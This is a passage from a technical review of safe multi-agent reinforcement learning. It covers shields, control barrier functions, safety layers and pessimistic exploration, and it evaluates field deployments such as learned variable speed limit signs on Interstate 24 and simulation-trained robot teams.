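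They also compared shielded agents with unshielded MAPPO agents. The shielded agents learned one after another, starting with those that did not depend on any others. In the line of cars, the cost was the sum of the gaps, so driving closer together lowered it. The shielded agents reached a cost of about 26,400, compared with about 71,900 for random driving behind the same shields. The best MAPPO policy reached about 16,900, but its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash. Other MAPPO policies often had costs above 100,000 because of penalties for unsafe states. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO policy.

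The comparison does not isolate the effect of the shield, because the two groups also used different learning algorithms. It does suggest that a shield can make learning easier by removing bad options, but may also block some risky behaviour with very high rewards.

Brorholt and colleagues wrote all the guarantees by hand, and they describe finding suitable ones as an art. A line of cars has a natural order, but at a junction a designer would have to decide which car gives way, which would lose some of the flexibility of a central shield.

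### Control barrier functions

Shields of this kind work with a finite list of states and actions. Robots and inverters usually set continuous values, for which a control barrier function is often more convenient. This is a function $h(s)$ that is non-negative in safe states. For two robots that must stay at least 0.5 metres apart, $h$ can be their distance minus 0.5. At every step, the filter requires

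$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the remaining safety margin the robots may use in one step. If they are 1.0 metre apart and $\alpha=0.2$, then $h$ is 0.5 now and must be at least 0.4 after the step. The robots may close the gap by at most 0.1 metres, or 0.05 metres each if they split this allowance equally. If they use all of it, they may close the gap by at most 0.08 metres in the next step. After $t$ steps, $h$ is at least $0.8^t\times0.5$, which approaches zero but never becomes negative.

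A small $\alpha$ slows the robots down while they are still far apart. With $\alpha=1$, they may use the whole margin in one step, so the filter intervenes only at the last moment.

To apply the rule, the filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed joint action $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{a}}\;\lVert\mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

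If both robots propose to move 0.08 metres towards each other, the filter reduces each move to 0.05 metres. When the predicted $h$ depends linearly on the actions, this calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. But the filter has to solve it at every step, and training may take millions of steps.

The simple distance function works if the robots can stop immediately. Real robots have momentum, so the function has to include their braking distance. Otherwise, they can satisfy the rule at one step and be unable to brake hard enough to satisfy it at the next.

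### A safety layer that may have no solution

The paper *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* adds a filter to MADDPG as a final layer of the policy network. It builds on a single-agent method by Dalal and colleagues (2018), which approximates the effect of an action on each safety quantity $c_j$ by a linear function:

$$c_j(s_{t+1})\approx c_j(s_t)+g_j(s_t)^{\top}\mathbf{a}$$

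For a team, $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, and the vector $g_j$ contains the estimated effect of each part of that action. The layer takes the agents' proposed actions and finds the closest joint action that keeps all the predicted quantities within their limits. The safety layer for batteries and buildings by Mylonas and colleagues works similarly.

Sometimes no joint action satisfies all the limits. Suppose two robots must stay at least 0.50 metres apart but are rolling towards each other and will be 0.40 metres apart at the next step if neither brakes. If each robot can add up to 0.06 metres to the gap by braking, the layer makes each add 0.05. If each can add only 0.04, the gap will be at most 0.48, and the optimisation problem has no solution. If the program then only reports an error, the robots receive no command even though they are about to get too close.

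The paper's remedy is soft constraints, which let the layer exceed a limit by some amount $\varepsilon$ but add a large penalty for doing so. With weaker brakes, both robots then brake as hard as they can, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02.

The penalty has to be large enough. Suppose the layer minimises half the sum of the squared changes plus $\rho\varepsilon$. With the stronger brakes and $\rho=0.03$, each robot adds only 0.03 metres, and they end up 0.46 metres apart although they could have kept to the limit. If $\rho$ is above 0.05, they keep to it. The theory of exact penalty functions shows more generally that, above a certain threshold, the soft version gives the same answer as the strict one whenever the strict one has a solution.

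The soft version led to far fewer breaches in the paper's experiments, including during learning. It cannot guarantee zero breaches, because the layer checks only one step ahead and the robots may already be in a state where a breach is unavoidable. A shield based on a game avoids such states in advance.

### Constraint-manifold control

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the quadratic program. Learned policies give each robot a nearby target position every eight steps. A controller that stays fixed during training then steers the robot towards the target and removes any part of the movement that would break a safety limit.

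For each limit $h(s)\ge0$, the controller keeps an extra number $\mu$, which must always equal the remaining safety margin. The difference $c=\mu-h(s)$ must therefore stay at zero. The states and margins for which $c=0$ form a surface, the constraint manifold. The controller changes the margin according to

$$\dot\mu=k(\mu)\,u_\mu,\qquad k(0)=0$$

where $\dot\mu$ is the rate of change of $\mu$, and $u_\mu$ is an extra control value with fixed bounds. As the margin approaches zero, so does the rate at which it can shrink, so it never reaches zero. This has much the same effect as the rule for control barrier functions.

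Keeping $c$ at zero is a linear condition on the robot's command $u$ and on $u_\mu$. Guo and colleagues solve it with a formula:

$$\begin{bmatrix}u\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=-J^{\dagger}\psi-\lambda J^{\dagger}c+B\hat u$$

The vector $\psi$ describes how $c$ would change if this robot did nothing, for example because a neighbour is approaching. The matrix $J$ describes how the robot's own commands change $c$, and its pseudoinverse $J^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest command that has a desired effect. The first term of the formula cancels the outside changes. The second term corrects small errors that have already built up, with a strength set by $\lambda$. The third term keeps the part of the desired movement $\hat u$ that runs along the surface and so leaves $c$ unchanged.

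The required distance between robots includes a braking margin. If two robots have a closing speed of 1 metre per second and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared, they need an extra $1^2/(2\times2)=0.25$ metres.

Guo and colleagues tested the method with three robots in each of six simulated environments, four in two dimensions and two with drones. A robot counts as safe if it never breaks a limit during a run, and as successful if it also reaches its goal. The table shows the percentages of safe and successful robots for the finished policies and for two simpler controllers, one without a filter and one with the filter but without learned targets.

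| Environment | Safe, no filter | Safe, filter only | Safe, filter and learning | Successful, filter only | Successful, filter and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 49.2 | 87.3 |
| LidarTarget | 62.4 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| LidarLine | 33.3 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 85.8 |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| LinearDrone | 74.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 42.9 | 93.7 |
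| CrazyFlie | 74.2 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 99.2 |

The filter provides most of the safety, but robots using it alone often got stuck or took poor routes. Learning provides most of the additional success in several environments.

Guo and colleagues also report violations below 2 per cent throughout training in all six environments, while agents trained with penalties or Lagrange multipliers were often unsafe early on. These percentages are per robot, so the share of runs with a breach can be higher. In LidarBicycle, 1.4 per cent of robots were unsafe in the final tests, which with three robots could mean a breach in up to about 4 per cent of runs.

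Policies trained with three robots also kept nearly all robots safe in teams of up to 21. The filter does not have to learn anything new when the team grows, which may explain why it worked much better than the other methods in larger teams.

The method's theorem promises that no breach will ever occur, so the remaining ones need an explanation. Guo and colleagues give four reasons:

- The theorem assumes that the controller acts continuously, while a computer acts in steps.
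- Each robot considers only its nearest neighbours, and these can change suddenly.
- A robot may face more limits at once than it can handle. On a flat surface it can satisfy at most two active limits exactly.
- Robots have to estimate their neighbours' positions and speeds from imperfect observations.

The theorem also assumes that the robot's motors are always strong enough to carry out the required command, and that each robot observes its neighbours' positions and velocities. These observations are not enough to determine how the braking margin is changing. The margin depends on how fast two robots approach each other, so its rate of change depends on both robots' accelerations, and a robot cannot tell from positions and velocities what acceleration a neighbour is choosing at that moment.

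Guo and colleagues estimate that training with the formula takes 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with over 5 days for a filter that solves a quadratic program. They calculated these times for 200,000 training iterations from measured speeds of about 5.9 iterations per second for their method and 0.4 for the quadratic-program filter.

### What TRIDENT guarantees

In *TRIDENT*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) also promise safety during training, for agents that combine discrete choices with continuous settings. A drone, for example, might choose which server to send data to and how fast to fly. They describe the safety constraints as hard, but the algorithm does not check individual actions. It updates policies under a limit on expected cost, much as MACPO does, and takes a recovery step when the cost is too high.

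Its safety theorem concerns the total excess over $K$ rounds of training:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi^t)-d\big)=O\big(\sqrt{K}\big)$$

A hundred times as many rounds may therefore bring ten times as much total excess cost. The average excess per round falls, but the theorem allows breaches throughout training. Like MACPO's theorem, it limits only expected cost.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards and costs, policies that change smoothly with their parameters, and estimates with limited variance. It also assumes that at least one policy stays strictly below every limit. One part of the algorithm also needs a closed-form physical model, such as equations for radio transmission and energy use, but uses it to estimate rewards, not to filter actions.

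Even under these assumptions, the proof has gaps. To learn discrete choices, the algorithm uses a smooth approximation whose error depends on a temperature $\tau$. It combines the results at $\tau$ and at a fixed temperature $\tau_0$, with a weight $w=\tau/(\tau_0-\tau)$, to cancel the largest part of the error. Meng and colleagues claim that the remaining error is proportional to $\tau^2$. But the coefficient of the next term in their own calculation is

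$$(1+w)\tau^2-w\tau_0^2=-\tau\tau_0$$

Since $\tau_0$ is fixed, this error is proportional to $\tau$.

The mistake matters more because the algorithm stops lowering the temperature at 0.1. The error then stops shrinking, and its possible contribution to the total excess grows in proportion to $K$, faster than the theorem allows. If the temperature kept falling towards zero, the errors of all rounds would add up to a finite amount. The proof also assumes that each recovery step reduces the excess by a fixed fraction, which an ordinary gradient step does not ensure.

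TRIDENT's simulated results are better than its proof guarantees. In a task with four drones, its reported violation rates for energy and coverage add up to 1.4 per cent, compared with 5.9 for MACPO and 31.0 for MADDPG. In a traffic task with eight vehicles, TRIDENT and a shielded method both had no collisions during training, but TRIDENT achieved a reward of 47.8, compared with 39.8 for the shielded method. The experiments suggest that careful policy updates can sometimes match a shield's safety record while giving up less reward, but the theorem does not explain why no collisions occurred.

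### The need for a model and a fallback

Critics of filters object that they need a reliable model and a safe fallback action, and that an engineer who already has both has solved the hard part of the problem. Engineers may lack them for tasks that involve physical interaction. Guo and colleagues say their method is less suitable for handling or transporting objects, which would include the task in which three robots carry a payload past an obstacle.

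The results in their table partly answer the objection. The filter's model was good enough to keep at least 96 per cent of robots safe, but without learning, fewer than half of the robots succeeded in three of the six environments. Avoiding a collision is much easier than working out how a team should share a crowded space, so agents can still have plenty to learn when a filter is in place.

Finding a fallback can be harder. A robot on a grid can stay where it is, but a car at speed cannot stop at once, and a drone that switches off its motors falls. For such systems the fallback has to be a whole policy, such as braking in lane or hovering. Brorholt and colleagues describe model-predictive shielding, which simulates the proposed action and allows it only if the fallback policy could keep the system safe from then on. The approach assumes that the simulation predicts the resulting state exactly.

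Droop control is an obvious candidate for the fallback controller in solar inverters, because it kept voltages within limits almost perfectly on the MAPDN networks. A filter could let agents look for settings that waste less energy, and switch to droop control when a predicted voltage was too high or too low. On MAPDN, the filter could check one step at a time, because an inverter's setting barely affects later steps. If batteries ran empty before the evening peak, switching at the peak would be too late. The filter would have to block the discharge hours earlier, which requires a forecast of the evening's demand.

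## Learning in simulation and deploying a fixed policy behind guards

Agents that explore only in a simulator cannot damage anything. Engineers can therefore train them with an ordinary algorithm, without a safe starting policy, a limit on each update or a filter on every exploratory action. The agents can crash as often as learning requires, and the simulator restarts each time. Constraints become necessary only when the policy moves to the real system, where it no longer explores.

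A fixed policy is also easier to check. Engineers can feed it live data and study its decisions before it controls anything, then install the same policy they tested. A policy that kept learning could behave differently after passing the test. Fixing the policies also stops agents from disturbing each other by learning or exploring, which removes two of the main causes of poor coordination.

The remaining risks are that the simulator differs from the real system and that the guards miss something harmful. Unusually detailed evidence on both risks comes from a motorway in Tennessee.

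### The speed-limit signs on Interstate 24

Interstate 24 near Nashville has electronic signs above the road that can change the speed limit. Traffic often stops and starts in the morning rush hour, and a driver who reaches the end of a queue at 70 miles per hour (mph) may crash into it. If four signs in a row show 60, 50, 40 and 30, the driver has about two miles to slow down.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes learned controllers that run 67 of these signs along 17 miles of the road, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. The road carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. On 8 March 2024 the learned system replaced a rule-based algorithm that set limits to reflect the measured traffic speed.

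Each sign is an agent, and all the agents use the same policy network. Every 30 seconds, an agent chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It observes the traffic speed near its own sign and near the next sign upstream, as well as the occupancy, which is the share of time that vehicles cover a sensor. It also receives the limit chosen by the next sign downstream. The agents choose in order, starting at the downstream end. If $i=1$ is the sign furthest downstream, the joint policy is

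$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{o})=\prod_i \pi(a_i\mid o_i,a_{i-1})$$

Each choice depends on the one before, so this is not a product policy. This dependence lets the signs create a gradual slowdown together, but they must communicate during operation.

Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch of the westbound road. In each two-hour run, heavy traffic and a busy slip road caused a queue during the first hour, and the flow then fell by half so that the queue could clear. Only 5 per cent of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, though those who did also slowed the cars behind them.

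Training addressed safety only through the reward, which had three terms. One penalized high speed limits in congested traffic, another encouraged neighbouring signs to lower their limits smoothly ahead of a queue, and the third encouraged high limits when traffic allowed them. There was no separate cost function and no constraint on one. Each agent also had its own reward, a slight departure from the standard cooperative model, in which the team shares one.

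The researchers then tested the policy with 34 agents on a simulated copy of the whole westbound stretch. Because the agents share one policy and use only local information, they needed no further training. Traffic flowed better and speeds varied less than with the rule-based algorithm first installed on the road.

### From a chosen limit to a posted one

The agents had learned to lower speed limits smoothly, but they could still break the road authority's rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an action mask and three guards for testing and deployment. The examples below list the signs in the order a driver passes them.

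**Largest step down.** A US federal manual allows the limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next in a slowdown, so 70, 60, 50 is legal but 70, 50, 30 is not. Invalid action masking enforces this rule. Suppose a sign shows 30, and the agent for the next sign upstream gives probabilities of 0.1 to 30, 0.3 to 40 and 0.6 to 50. The mask sets the probability of 50 to zero and rescales the other two to 0.25 for 30 and 0.75 for 40. If the agent chooses 40, the next sign upstream may show at most 50. The rule does not restrict increases, so a sign that shows 70 may follow one that shows 30.

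**Speed matching.** Posted limits must stay close to the actual traffic speed, partly so that the authority can explain them to drivers. If an agent chooses 30, the guard instead posts the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, as long as the drop to the next sign is still allowed. With traffic at 44 mph, the sequence 30, 50 becomes 50, 50. The sequence 30, 30 becomes 40, 30, because a drop from 50 to 30 would be too large. The guard makes a similar correction when an agent chooses 70 on a crowded road, but it does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60.

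Some stretches have a permanent local maximum of 65 or 55 mph, which the agents did not learn about in training. If the second sign stands on a 65 mph stretch and the third on a 55 mph stretch, the guard changes 70, 70, 70 to 70, 65, 55.

The **no-single-bounce rule** prevents the limit from rising for just one sign and then falling again. In the sequence 30, 60, 50, the guard lowers the middle sign to the higher of its two neighbours, which gives 30, 50, 50. A rise that lasts for two signs, as in 30, 60, 50, 40, is allowed. An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives a version of the rule that uses the lower neighbour, which would produce 30, 30, 50 and keep drivers at 30 for longer.

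The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before it posts them. All these rules concern the numbers on the signs, and only speed matching also needs a measurement. The guards therefore do not have to predict how traffic will respond, which makes them much simpler than a shield for moving robots. They can enforce the display rules at every step, but they cannot guarantee that drivers slow down or avoid a crash.

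The rules also limit what the agents can achieve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that speed matching prevents agents from slowing traffic well before a stop-and-go wave, a strategy that might dissolve the wave.

### Six months of decisions

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the system made 34,032,683 decisions. The table shows the average daily percentage of decisions that went to the signs unaltered after masking, and the percentage that each guard changed. "Standard signs" have the usual maximum of 70 mph.

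| Signs and period | Unaltered after masking | Speed matching | Local maximum | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, westbound | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| All, eastbound | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Standard, westbound | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Standard, eastbound | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Standard, westbound peak | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Standard, eastbound peak | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

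Across all the signs, the guards changed roughly 5 million decisions. Most were routine, because an agent whose local maximum is below 70 triggers the guard whenever it chooses 70 on an open road.

The 98.4 per cent figure for westbound standard signs is limited evidence about the learned policy. A decision counts as unaltered even if the mask had already removed the agent's preferred choice, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often that happened. The figure also includes nights and other quiet hours, when 70 is usually the obvious choice. During peak hours, which are a harder test, the guards changed 7 per cent of westbound decisions and 13.5 per cent of eastbound ones.

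The agents had trained on westbound traffic only, and the simulated tests also used the westbound road. This may partly explain why the eastbound agents needed nearly twice as many corrections at peak times, although the two directions also have different traffic patterns.

### Better warnings

Four miles of the road have 276 high-resolution cameras, which let researchers reconstruct traffic speeds in much more detail than the roadside radar sensors do. Zhang and colleagues used the camera data to simulate the journeys of individual cars past seven westbound signs on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. If a car's speed fell below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 when the car passed it.

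The learned system gave this warning in 88.6 per cent of cases, and the rule-based algorithm would have given it in 74.4 per cent, so the learned system missed fewer than half as many. It did this without a higher share of false warnings, which made up 1.6 per cent of its warnings, compared with 1.7 per cent for the rule-based algorithm.

In the comparison, the rule-based algorithm received the same live data as the learned system but did not control the signs, so both systems' decisions were judged on traffic that had responded to the learned system. If few drivers obeyed the signs, this probably made little difference.

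The source of the test data mattered almost as much as the choice of algorithm. When the researchers tested the learned system against the same radar data it used as input, it appeared to give 98.0 per cent of the warnings, but cameras showed slow traffic that the radar averages had hidden. With camera data for both input and testing, the same policy would have given 94.0 per cent of the warnings, so better sensors could remove about half of the remaining misses without any new learning.

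The learned system's signs also responded faster to unexpected congestion, taking less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm. Reports of such events took more than nine minutes to reach the traffic centre's database, and some staff began to treat unusual sign changes as a clue that something had happened.

### What happened to crashes

Zhang and colleagues also report a 26 per cent fall in the crash rate, based on a preliminary comparison of the year before the variable limits began on 20 June 2023 with the year after. They counted the signs as active whenever the limit was below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran recorded traffic data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

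| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. The reported 26 per cent matches the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise. The rise might indicate what would have happened without the signs, but the two percentages cannot simply be added. Dividing the two ratios gives $0.859/1.123=0.765$, a relative fall of about 24 per cent. Even this estimate is valid only if crashes at active and inactive times would otherwise have followed the same trend.

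The monthly rates correspond to about 221 crashes in the year before and 190 in the year after at times when the signs were active. If crashes occur independently, chance would produce a difference of this size about one time in eight. The fall in secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, is much harder to attribute to chance. It fits the purpose of the signs, but other changes on the road could have contributed.

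None of these figures compares learned with rule-based control. The analysis combines both, and the learned agents controlled the signs for only about 15 of the first 52 weeks of use. The crash data are therefore evidence about variable speed limits in general, and the evidence about the learned policy comes from the warning data.

*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) suggests that speed limits could also reduce delays. It estimates that ideal limits could have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, or 58.5 per cent, from 5.6 kilometres of the same road over eight congested days, with daily reductions between 17 and 89 per cent. This is a modelled upper target, not a measurement of the learned system. Agents that must keep limits close to the current traffic speed may be unable to reach it.

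### How far the simulator was from the road

In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between simulated and real observations with the Wasserstein distance. It gives the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the values in one set of data to make them match another:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\big[\lVert x-y\rVert\big]$$

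Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions, and $\Gamma(P,Q)$ is the set of all ways to pair their values. If every simulated speed were 5 mph lower than its real counterpart, the distance for speed would be 5.

They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and from the westbound peak on each of ten real days. The simulated runs were very similar to each other, and the real days varied more. On average, though, a real day differed more from the simulated runs than from another real day. One reason may be that the agents' sensors sent data every minute in training and every 30 seconds on the road.

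The policy still worked despite this mismatch, judging by the low rate of corrections and the later results on warnings. But the distance measures only differences in what the agents observe. Two systems can produce similar speeds and occupancies and still respond differently when a sign changes from 60 to 40. That response matters most for control, and it depends on how many drivers obey. The results also come from a single case, so they don't show how large a mismatch a policy can tolerate.

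### Robot teams behind collision barriers

The Robotarium is a laboratory with small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained teams entirely in simulation on eight tasks, such as moving materials and finding landmarks. They used four algorithms, including QMIX and MAPPO, and ran the best policy for each combination of task and algorithm five times on the real robots. Control barrier functions adjusted the robots' commands to prevent collisions.

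No robots collided in these 160 runs. The true collision rate could still be nearly 2 per cent, but the result is good evidence that the barriers worked on hardware, even with policies that performed poorly.

Task performance was much less predictable. In one task, robots had to catch a more agile "prey". A team trained with PQN, a Q-learning method that collects data from many simulations at once, tagged the prey 4.4 times per run in simulation but only 1.4 times in reality. A QMIX team did better in reality, with 3.6 tags per run compared with 0.4 in simulation. With only five runs each, these averages are imprecise. Jain and colleagues attribute the large gaps to small errors that grow during a run. If a robot is slightly out of position, the prey may turn in another direction, which changes the rest of the run. They point out that simulating each robot accurately does not ensure an accurate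 simulation of the team.

A common remedy is to randomise the simulator so that the agents cannot rely on its exact behaviour. Jain and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions during training and repeated the prey task in 15 real runs for each policy.

| Tags per run | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| PQN, without noise | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| PQN, with noise | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| QMIX, without noise | 0.3 | 2.6 |
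| QMIX, with noise | 1.7 | 1.8 |

For PQN, noise nearly tripled the real-world score and reduced the drop in score between simulation and reality from 47 to 30 per cent. For QMIX, noise almost closed this gap, but the real-world score fell. A smaller gap therefore helps predict a team's performance but does not always mean better performance.

The guard can also differ between simulation and reality. The JaxRobotarium simulator includes collision barriers, so agents can learn how the barriers change their commands. But the real robots use different software to solve the barriers' optimisation problem, and Jain and colleagues observed that the two versions can return different answers to the same problem. The barriers on the real robots may therefore correct a policy's movements in ways that did not occur during training.

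### One hundred cars on the same motorway

In November 2022, before the signs used learned controllers, researchers tested 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24. The cars were meant to save fuel by smoothing out stop-and-go waves. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the controllers were trained. In the single-lane simulator, a lead vehicle repeated a drive recorded on the same motorway, followed by one automated car and then a line of simulated human drivers.

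Each car thus learned as a single agent, with no other learning cars around it. On the road, the cars did not communicate with each other, but a central server sent them target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old. The test is therefore evidence about the large-scale use of simulation-trained controllers, but provides little evidence about agents that learn to cooperate.

The researchers developed two versions of the controller. In the first, the policy chose the car's acceleration, and a failsafe overrode it with hard braking whenever

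$$\frac{h}{v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_{\text{lead}}}<6\ \text{seconds}$$

where $h$ is the gap to the car ahead in metres, and $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the two speeds in metres per second. The left side is the time to a collision, calculated as if the automated car were going somewhat faster than it is. Without this exaggeration, two cars at the same speed would never appear to be on course for a collision, even with a gap of one metre. With it, two cars at 30 metres per second must stay at least 30 metres apart, or one second.

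The failsafe was active during training, whereas the agents for the speed-limit signs trained without their mask. The policy lost reward whenever it triggered the failsafe, so it could learn to keep a safe distance by itself and was discouraged from relying on the failsafe for normal braking.

In the road test, the researchers used the second version, in which the policy only adjusts the speed and gap settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control. The manufacturer's system still controls how hard the car accelerates or brakes. This gives the learned policy less freedom, but it also prevents the policy from directly controlling the most safety-critical part of the system.

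In simulations where 4 per cent of cars were automated, the chosen controller raised fuel economy in a stop-and-go wave from 37.9 to between 46 and 49 miles per gallon, depending on how the server set the target speeds. It made almost no difference in free-flowing traffic. Jang and colleagues took an earlier road test with four cars as evidence that their simulator was close to reality. Using recorded drives probably makes the simulator more realistic, since the wave the car meets comes from real traffic.

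### When the system changes

A fixed policy keeps the faults it had when training ended. The agents on Interstate 24 miss about 11 per cent of the warnings they should give, and they will not improve with more time on the road. They also cannot adapt to changes that their observations do not reveal. If many more drivers began to obey the signs, each change in the speed limit would slow traffic more than before, but the agents would keep choosing limits as if most drivers ignored the signs. On a power network, new solar panels or a rerouted line can change how strongly an inverter affects the voltage, and a fixed policy would continue to act on the old relationship.

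The motorway policy has shown no sign of such trouble so far. The guards left 98.4 per cent of westbound and 97.5 per cent of eastbound decisions at standard signs unaltered in the first seven weeks, and almost exactly the same shares over six months. But performance can decline without raising the rate of corrections. A sign that shows 50 just before a queue moving at 10 mph can satisfy every guard and still fail to give the warning drivers need. Operators have to measure warnings or crashes separately to notice such a decline.

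When engineers find a problem, they can change the simulator, train a new policy and test it again. On Interstate 24, a new version of the software runs on live data for about a month without controlling the signs, and then has to pass the transport authority's acceptance tests. Zhang and colleagues report 16 software releases by December 2024, which included new functions and data sources as well as changes to the control algorithm. A month is quick enough when traffic increases gradually, but far too slow when a storm cuts a power line. Until a new policy is ready, the power network has to rely on its guards or a conventional controller.

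Retraining also requires engineers to know what has changed and to reproduce it in the simulator. If they can't, the agents can learn the new behaviour only from the real system, where their mistakes have consequences again.

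## Learning on the real system from a known safe starting point

Every simulator has errors, and agents cannot discover them by practicing in that simulator. Data from the real system reflect its current behavior, including effects that no engineer thought to model. Supporters of learning in place therefore conclude that agents must do some of their learning on the system they control.

Under this proposal, agents on a working power network would start from a safe joint policy, such as droop control or a tested policy from a simulator, and expand from it cautiously instead of exploring freely. If this works, it avoids the main weakness of Lagrange multipliers, which rise only after the agents have exceeded the limit. It also needs no complete list of dangerous joint actions, because the agents gradually learn how far they can safely go.

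### Expanding from a safe policy

The usual method is pessimistic safe exploration:

1. The agents run the safe policy and record what happens.
2. A statistical model uses the data to estimate the expected cost of other policies, with an error bar for each estimate.
3. The algorithm keeps only those policies whose worst plausible cost, the estimate plus the error bar, is within the limit.
4. From these, it picks a policy that promises a high reward or useful information. The agents run it, and the process repeats from step 2.

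Suppose a team of delivery robots may average at most one minor contact per run. The robots are known to be safe at a top speed of 1.0 metre per second, and the engineers want them to go faster. The table shows the estimated contacts per run at four speeds.

| Top speed (m/s) | At the start | After runs at 1.2 m/s | After runs at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
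| 1.2 | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 0.7 ± 0.25 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| 1.6 | 0.9 ± 1.1 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |

At the start, the robots may drive at 1.2 metres per second, where the worst plausible cost is 0.9, but not at 1.4 metres per second, where the worst plausible cost is 1.4 and exceeds the limit. Runs at 1.2 shrink the error bar for that speed and also for 1.4, because the model assumes that similar speeds have similar costs. This lowers the worst plausible cost at 1.4 to 0.95, so the robots may try that speed. They never try 1.6. An algorithm that ignored the error bars would have chosen 1.6 at the start, because the estimated cost at that speed was 0.9, and would probably have exceeded the limit.

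This caution can reduce reward. The true cost at 1.6 could still be 0.9, and the robots may never learn this. Error bars also shrink slowly. If the number of contacts has a standard deviation of 1 from run to run, and the error bar is two standard errors, reaching ±0.1 at one speed takes 400 runs, and reaching ±0.05 takes 1,600.

### What engineers must know beforehand

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm for a single agent. The algorithm uses a Gaussian process to model how the state changes after each action, and it calculates the cost of a policy by simulating the policy in this model. The Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is small near recorded data and large elsewhere.

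Checking a policy against every plausible version of the system is intractable. The algorithm therefore draws $M$ random versions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ and, as data arrive, adjusts them to stay within the error bars. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M$$

where the margin $\Delta$ covers the difference between the real system and the closest of the sampled versions. Among the policies that pass, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted reward that also visits sufficiently uncertain states. It stops exploring when no safe policy does so.

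Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the limit on expected cost, and that learning ends after a finite number of runs. Engineers must supply a prior model, from a simulator or from recorded data, and a bound on how far the real system can differ from it. They also need at least one policy that stays below the limit, with some margin, in every system within that bound.

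The final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. A car that has learned to pass an obstacle on the left may never discover a faster route on the right, because the routes in between lead through the obstacle.

Guaranteeing safety this way would become much harder for a team. If each random version has a probability $p$ of being close enough to the real system, then the required number for a failure probability of at most $\delta$ is

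$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

The lower bound on $p$ in the proof shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If the bound is 1 per cent for one robot, the algorithm needs 299 versions for 95 per cent confidence. Modelling two robots together doubles the number of variables, so the bound falls to 0.01 per cent if nothing else changes, and the algorithm needs about 30,000 versions. With three robots, it needs about 3 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

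### Agents that take turns

For teams, the closest result comes from Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ tracks every agent's incentives. If agent $i$ changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others keep theirs, its own expected return $J_i$ changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$:

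$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

A cooperative team is the simplest case, where $\Phi$ is the shared expected return. The game is constrained if the agents' joint policy must also keep expected costs within limits.

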